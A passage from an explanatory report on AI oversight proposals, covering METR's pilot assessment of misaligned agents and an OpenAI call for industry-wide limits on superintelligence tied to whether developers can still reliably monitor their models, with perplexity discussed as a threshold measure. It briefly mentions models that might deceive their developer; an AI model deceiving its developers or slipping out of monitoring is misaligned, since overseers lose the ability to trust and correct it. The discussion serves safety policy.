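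A periodic assessment also goes out of date as the company trains new models. METR's pilot covered misaligned agents, not criminal misuse, so it couldn't have shown that any particular model was safe to sell. Such assessments would have to supplement release tests rather than replace them.

#### Limits agreed before training stronger models

The newest proposal would apply even earlier. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor their models.

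OpenAI wants common rules because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors are less cautious. It had paused its own training without knowing whether others were applying similar standards.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity could be an early measure of general progress, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can build a weapon or would deceive its developer.

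According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
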